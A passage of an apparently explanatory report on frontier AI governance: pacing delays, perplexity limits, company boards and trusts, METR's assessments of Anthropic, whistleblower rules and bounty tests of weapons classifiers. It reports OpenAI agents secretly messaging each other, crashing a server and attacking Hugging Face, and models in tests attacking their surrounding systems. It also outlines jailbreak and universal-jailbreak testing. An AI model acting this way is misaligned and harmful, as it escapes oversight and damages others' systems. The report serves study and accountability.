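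| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can fully automate AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait applied to one model after another can postpone a milestone by more than 14 days, because each wait slows the research that leads to the next model. The total delay is still shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

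These figures all come from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, so the agreement between the two groups does not independently confirm them. Lifland describes the estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule applies to every small improvement from January 2027. The 14-day figures depend on the wait staying in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

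### Limits that every company would share

If one company's delay moves the date so little, a shared limit might do more. On the day Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

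A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower perplexity after pretraining usually means a more capable model, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for developers.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare. A perplexity score doesn't show whether a model can do anything in particular, such as attack a power station. It also leaves out improvements made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

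Larsen and colleagues add that companies could cheat. Suppose a developer trained a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would pass any limit. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one or struggle to decide whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

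Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. If researchers keep finding better training methods while a limit is in force, the first company to break or escape the limit could pull ahead very quickly. Someone could also steal the unused methods. Nearly every way of slowing AI has some version of this problem, including Anthropic's delay. They still favour a perplexity limit, since even a temporary slowdown gives people more time, and they think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test for all companies.

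Anthropic was more critical. On 4 December its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate on better measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

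The last objection is about displacement. OpenAI had counted its frontier reinforcement learning among its riskiest work because the models in those runs are very capable and have access to tools and networks. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore move effort into the stage that OpenAI had just paused for safety reasons. Larsen and colleagues accept that later training might produce an AI researcher better than any human, but they see this as a reason to add further limits.

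The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap would slow the experiments that continue during a pretraining delay, which offset most of the six weeks in its model. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases as well as enforce a waiting period. Lifland supports that power but expects officials and companies to disagree about which models are too dangerous.

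Companies that agree to slow down together also risk breaking competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. A legal limit on every developer would avoid much of this difficulty because the companies wouldn't have to make a deal with each other. A delay that one company chooses alone would also avoid much of it, but would leave competitors free to continue.

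### What a delay has to achieve

Most of the benefit of delaying a model's release comes from what the developer does with the time. Suppose a model causes 10 units of harm a month and stays on sale for 24 months, for a total of 240. If its developer releases and retires it two months late, the total is still 240. If the release is late but a successor replaces the model on the original date, the total falls to 220. If the developer spends the two months building a safeguard that prevents half the harm, the total is 120 even with the later retirement date.

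The risk of losing control of an advanced model depends on how much safety work is finished before that model exists. Anthropic's staff transfers could therefore affect this risk more than the date of its training run. Suppose a company has 1,000 people working on capabilities and 200 on safety. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety would increase the safety staff by half and reduce the capabilities staff by only a tenth. The transferred staff would need time to learn, and the effect would fade if they returned to their old jobs in January. The estimate of two to three days measures how far the date moves, so it doesn't include the transfers' effect on safety work.

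Rivals can also cancel the benefit of a pause. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without leading to wider deliberation. In August, by contrast, Altman said that the field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). A leader's delay may also slow some of its followers. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of US models and could steal US methods, so they would have less to copy if US companies slowed down.

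The argument also applies in reverse, since a leader that speeds up gives its followers more to copy. Amodei concedes that staying ahead accelerates the whole field, but he thinks the leader has the most power to spread good practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this influence doesn't justify the acceleration if even the leader's precautions are inadequate.

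Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted future slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the frontier, and wanted companies to use the time to add "serious preventative controls", which he thought were still missing.

OpenAI built protections that outlasted its two-week pause, and some of its tests suggest they helped. These simulated tests encouraged models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the tests itself, and the escape in September shows that its protections still had serious gaps.

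Anthropic's delay is too recent to judge in the same way. An outside assessor could compare the company's security and alignment in November and January, and check whether it waited to start the training run until both met the higher standard. If the company starts the run on the planned date without meeting that standard, the delay will have done little more than move the risk to January.

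## Boards, internal review bodies and outside assessors

In 2026, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decided when to slow down and when to start again. But boards, committees and outside assessors matter most when executives want to go ahead and somebody else thinks they shouldn't.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate, who decides. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can then require more safeguards or halt a release. The foundation can also remove the business's directors, who can dismiss Altman.

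At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, must both approve each risk report. Both are co-founders, so the officer meant to check the chief executive has a similar stake in the company's success. The board can overrule them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The Trust itself has to approve a report only if the report relies heavily on marginal risk.

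Much less is public about Google DeepMind, which removed the names of its internal review councils from its framework in 2025. It belongs to Alphabet and has no independent board like that of OpenAI's foundation. Its leaders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Alphabet's founders hold just over half of its shareholder votes. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Alphabet's chief executive or Alphabet's board could presumably stop a model. Outsiders don't know which of them normally decides, or whether a safety council can hold back a model that managers want to launch.

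| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee, boards | The contract that defines the committee's approval right |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, and the trust by changing the board | How often either has disagreed with management |
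| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Unclear | Presumably Alphabet's management and board | Most of the process |

### The week OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. Its directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They said he hadn't been consistently candid with them but gave no examples.

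More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to lose money because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last. The staff could take their knowledge to Microsoft, which already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. If they had gone, many of them would have kept building frontier models at a company with no nonprofit board, so a decision meant to keep OpenAI accountable could have moved the risk there.

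The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was a failed attempt to put safety ahead of profit, as people often describe it. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, safety was part of the dispute even though the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model, because a board can't judge whether a launch is safe if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it.

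The crisis therefore only partly shows what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous release. The directors in 2023 gave staff almost no reason to support them. A board that could cite a failed safety test might keep the support of more staff, particularly if it delayed one product and left the chief executive in place. But the employees' shares would still lose value if the delay was expensive.

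### What OpenAI's foundation can do now

OpenAI reorganized its safety committee in 2024 under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's concerns.

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation kept control through special shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions.

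One condition of the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If waiting two months to release a model would cost OpenAI $1 billion, its directors are supposed to ignore the loss to shareholders, even though directors of most companies could weigh it against the danger.

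Directors could still get around this rule by arguing that OpenAI needs the $1 billion to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead serves the mission. Anthropic has used similar reasoning in public. An attorney general would find it hard to prove that directors who made this argument were really thinking about shareholders.

The foundation checks such decisions mainly through the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings (Fortune, 2025). Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed OpenAI's original plan, called the final terms a substantial improvement, partly because the foundation has the power to halt a release.

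Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested model delays twice and that its requests for more data had also delayed a release at other times. He said he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which cited the testimony in a September report, notes that the public still doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers. There is no public record of the committee permanently blocking a model.

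Kolter's testimony is the clearest evidence that a body above management has delayed the release of a frontier model. Kolter leads the committee, but he testified under oath. His testimony doesn't establish how much harm the delays prevented. They may have done a lot of good if OpenAI used the extra time to fix a faulty filter, but if it only finished some paperwork, users got the same flawed model a little later.

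### What the committee may not have seen

The attack on Hugging Face happened long before any public release of the models involved. Not For Private Gain traces earlier decisions inside OpenAI. The company's agents, which staff meant to keep separate, had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later, before the attack.

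OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about any of this. The committee can oversee development as well as releases, but it can act only on what it is told or finds out. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public sign that the foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the business. A committee like this could examine every launch carefully and still miss the danger of tests that run for weeks beforehand. In that case, reviews before a launch would protect customers better than they protect outsiders such as Hugging Face.

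The foundation's independence is also incomplete. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only foundation director who didn't also sit on the company's board, so the other directors had to supervise a company they also helped to run. The foundation needed at least two such independent directors by late October 2026, under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two directors OpenAI added in July joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

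Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight more. It considered three potentially broken, including the duty to consider only the mission, and rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The high number of presumptions shows that outsiders often had nothing to check. The report's authors aren't neutral, since they work for two groups that campaign for stricter oversight of AI, one of which is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

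Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that, if it lists on the stock market, the foundation would keep its special shares and the committee would keep its contractual rights.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders didn't think that was enough. According to Anthropic, they objected that the law lets directors balance the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. If directors always favour shareholders, only shareholders can sue, and they have little reason to.

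Anthropic gave the power to choose some of its directors to trustees whose job is to protect its public purpose. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design. The five trustees would at first choose one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They would also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

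In August 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company planned to give its founders extra votes to help protect them from shareholder pressure. Fortune described the final arrangement in October, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. Under it, the trust elects a majority of the board, and trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote.

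If the board held back a finished model for six months and Anthropic's share price halved, every other shareholder might want the model released. Together they would still have only 49.9 percent of the vote on most matters, and they couldn't replace the directors the trust had chosen. In this respect, Anthropic's directors have more protection from investors than those of almost any other listed company.

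Investors could still sell their shares, which would reduce the value of employees' pay and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing power. The people who reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023 also had no vote on the board. Under Anthropic's arrangement, staff who can leave and suppliers who can refuse credit still have influence.

It also protects the founders from shareholders, but does less to protect the public from the founders' own decisions. Amodei and McCandlish approve the company's risk reports, and as co-founders they also share control of the 50.1 percent vote. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The pledges weaken their financial motive to take risks, but they might still rush for other reasons, such as believing that Anthropic must reach powerful AI before its rivals do.

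If the founders rushed, the trust would have to either persuade the directors to intervene or choose new directors. That would be slow, and the trustees would depend heavily on the company for information, though they can request an outside review. There is no public example of the trust overruling management on a release, perhaps because it has never needed to or because such disagreements stay private.

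The trust's powers have no end date, but they can change. The 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders alter the trust without its consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' share counts towards the total, the founders could block a change that investors wanted but couldn't make one alone. The trust would then depend partly on the founders, whom it is meant to supervise.

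OpenAI has the stricter rule, since its directors must ignore shareholders' profits on safety matters, but most of the people applying it also sit on the board of the business. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against safety, but trustees who hold no shares directly choose most of them. There is no known case so far of either arrangement stopping a finished model that executives were determined to release.

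### METR's work inside Anthropic

Boards get most of their information from the company, so they can miss a problem that its managers have missed or played down. Outside assessors can help if they see the same evidence as staff and can publish their conclusions.

METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning before it had much access. METR (2026) judged that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work.

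From 12 August to 29 October, METR did a much larger study at Anthropic. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic staff shared test scores for unreleased models and internal training data with METR. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). These dates matter because an unannounced model may spend months helping to build its successor. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

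Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They drew partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

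METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

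In effect, METR found that the public report understated how much AI might be accelerating the work. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it made an uncertain figure very close to the threshold sound clearly below it. Only an assessor who could read both versions would have caught this.

### The threshold and what came after

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argued from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

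She also showed that this threshold may be reached too late to provide much warning. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times, to double the overall pace. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour must speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate of the labour speed-up needed by now is ten times.

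This fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average, though METR treated these as very loose evidence. The calculation depends on simple assumptions about how labour and computing power combine. If it is even roughly right, a company could transform its researchers' work long before its rate of progress doubled. A threshold based on researchers' output would give a board more time to act than one based on the rate of progress.

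METR published its findings on 5 November. That week, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold. The order of these events doesn't establish that METR caused the announcement. Anthropic had the same internal data, had warned investors that the threshold was close and based its decision partly on future models. METR had also been working with Anthropic's staff since August, so it might have influenced them long before it published. Anthropic's drafts and internal messages could help settle the question.

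### How independent the assessors are

In October, Anthropic made METR's access broader and more permanent. Anthropic calls this access "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and compares the assessors to examiners who work inside banks. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic, and can use its internal tools. Anthropic could veto METR's report on the earlier review of misaligned models. It can no longer veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

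METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. This is useful, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence for themselves. METR admitted that the redactions in its November study left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

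Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and bank examiners because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify many of METR's people from assessing Anthropic.

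The objection about authority is correct, because METR can't stop a release, fine the company or force it to produce a document. The objection about closeness is plausible, but METR's conduct in 2026 counts against it. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and its public wording in November. An assessor that mainly wanted another invitation would have had good reason to be gentler. METR is also funded by donations and took no fee for the November study, so it avoids the most obvious problem with the auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories paid. But Anthropic still chooses who gets in, so METR could lose the access it needs to do its best work.

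Anthropic has said that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Both get less access than METR and have more limited publishing rights. Accenture is a surprising choice because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025 and earns money by helping clients use AI. It may still do good technical work, but its clients and wider business give it more reason than METR has to avoid a public argument with Anthropic.

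### Assessors at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave or what happens inside them. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

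The scope of an assessor's agreement may matter more than the redactions. Suppose OpenAI invites an assessor to study how well it monitors finished models, and the assessor hears that engineers have turned monitoring off for some tests. If the agreement doesn't cover tests, the assessor may have no right to see the records or publish the finding. The example is plausible because monitoring of the agents' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack.

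Delaying publication can also remove much of a finding's value. If an assessor discovers in March that a safeguard fails but publishes in June, a model released in April will have been on sale for two months. OpenAI may need some delay to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. A fixed deadline, after which the assessor could publish regardless, would protect both interests. Software security researchers often use such deadlines.

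An earlier METR pilot, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, assessed the danger of misaligned agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found that no company had redacted information important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A shared assessment makes it harder for one developer to excuse weak controls by pointing to its rivals' secrecy. But if most developers rely on METR, they will share any blind spots it has. There would also be fewer people able to replace METR if it lost access to one company.

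### The White House Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026 after meeting President Trump. They promised to use internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking. They also agreed to outside assessments and to an independent board-level committee that would review reports on the controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

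This goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which said little about who inside a company should have the power to act. But the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the agreement a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) also considers it a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered.

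A board committee's value depends on who can replace its members. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could eventually remove directors who blocked a model he wanted to release. Meta could therefore satisfy the wording of the commitment without giving anyone the power to resist him. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee when it signed the agreement, and Anthropic had already promised to admit METR. The agreement may have changed little at these two companies, though it could make reversing those steps more embarrassing.

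### Staff who raise concerns

A committee or assessor may never hear about a danger if the employees who notice it stay silent or their managers ignore them. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, according to Duball's account of the report. If that is right, OpenAI had been warned, and a better hotline wouldn't have solved the problem unless someone with authority had to respond to the reports.

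In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the provision should never have existed. The company then released former employees from the promise. Even if OpenAI never acted on the threat, it could have kept people from giving warnings, and nobody can count how many they withheld.

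Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some agreements. In July 2024 McCandlish said the company wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Anthropic later put a similar promise in its scaling policy. These promises help former employees describe a danger in general terms, but confidentiality rules may still prevent them from publishing the evidence.

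In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, called for wider whistleblower protection in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other channels had failed.

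California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger, update them monthly on the company's response, and pass the reports to directors at least every three months. It also bars companies from retaliating against these employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and notices agents sending each other strange messages might not qualify. The schedule is also slow for a fast-moving problem. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so a report filed on 27 June might not have reached a director before the damage was done.

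## Tests of the safeguards that frameworks triggered

A safeguard can win approval from a company's committee, its board and an outside reviewer and still fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters for weapons-related content that its staff built and installed in response to its scaling policy.

### How the weapons filters work

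Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what its Claude models may and may not help with. Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. Staff use the rules to generate many artificial conversations, both harmless and harmful, and train the filters to tell them apart.

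The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one filter for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But they required 23.7 percent more computing power, and Claude refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests.

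*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already done. If the probe gives a conversation a high enough score for suspicion, a separate AI model checks both sides of it, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic for a closer look, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal.

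The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are wrongly refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. If one request in 1,000 came from a biologist and the system refused a tenth of those requests, the overall refusal rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but the biologists would find the model very frustrating.

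Anthropic estimates that the new system adds about 1 percent to computing costs. This weakens the argument that careful companies can't afford to act alone. When a rival runs without a filter, managers have far less reason to switch off one that adds 1 percent to computing costs than one that adds nearly a quarter.

### Paying people to break the filters

Anthropic tested the filters by offering outsiders bounties for getting past them. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all dangerous questions in a field. Each method had to work on eight questions about weapons. An AI grader scored each answer and counted it as harmful if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. A method that worked on more than five of the eight was a "high-risk vulnerability".

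Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in this way, including two intermediate designs.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost, older filters = 100 | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
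| Probe plus filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The final system clearly uses less computing power, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the older filters' failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between some of the tests, and the filters protected different models.

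The results also depend on who does the testing. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme attracts people who want the reward, and a state weapons laboratory could spend far more than 1,700 hours.

An attack that gets past the safeguards can still make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked against the older filters and found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one and 49 percent under the other. They warn that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

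### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so it also measures how much effort it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. In December 2025, it reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed for two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that some models went from resisting jailbreaks for 10 minutes to resisting them for 7 hours.

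Davies, who works at AISI, also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. He attributes the gains to engineering work. His finding suggests that better protection depends on a company deciding to fund that work. If models automatically became harder to misuse as they grew more capable, frameworks would deserve little credit for the improvement.

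Companies have put very uneven effort into their safeguards. In testing, it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. That gap fits Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic had concentrated on too few subjects.

The hours a human expert needs to find a jailbreak also become a less useful measure of protection once attackers can automate the work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

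FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimates how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. It ran about 1,500 attacks, mostly built from publicly known techniques, against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, and that no universal jailbreak was found for either model below an estimated $14,000. Some attacks succeeded against xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for one of these two models and $278 for the other.

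The two models whose filters held came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with SaferAI's highest framework scores. Four models are too few to show that the frameworks caused the difference, and both companies may have wanted strong filters for other reasons. Google and xAI had also published frameworks, so publishing one did not guarantee a strong filter.

Passing the test doesn't make a model secure, as FAR.AI warns. Adam Gleave, who runs the organisation, said the test was deliberately not the hardest possible, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast. FAR.AI's test found no serious gap in Fable 5 a few weeks after another test had exposed one. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports. Anthropic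 fixed the problem and restored access on 1 July. By the end of that month, Fable 5 was at the top of FAR.AI's ranking.

Anthropic paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Amodei put it (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). A filter that was adequate for last year's model may allow more harm this year even if it lets through the same share of requests, because each answer from a more capable model is more useful.

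### What a filter keeps from a novice

A weapons filter can prevent harm only if the answers it blocks would have helped the person asking. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

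Participants spent eight weeks working without guidance in a real laboratory. They used harmless materials to perform tasks similar to some of those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core set, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people can learn things by watching someone handle cells that they can't learn from text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

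The companies had switched off their safety classifiers for the trial, so it compared novices using unfiltered models with novices who had no AI help, which is what a perfect filter would achieve on these subjects. One of the models was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic normally protects with Constitutional Classifiers. If the models really made no difference, even a perfect filter on Opus 4 would have prevented no harm from novices like these.

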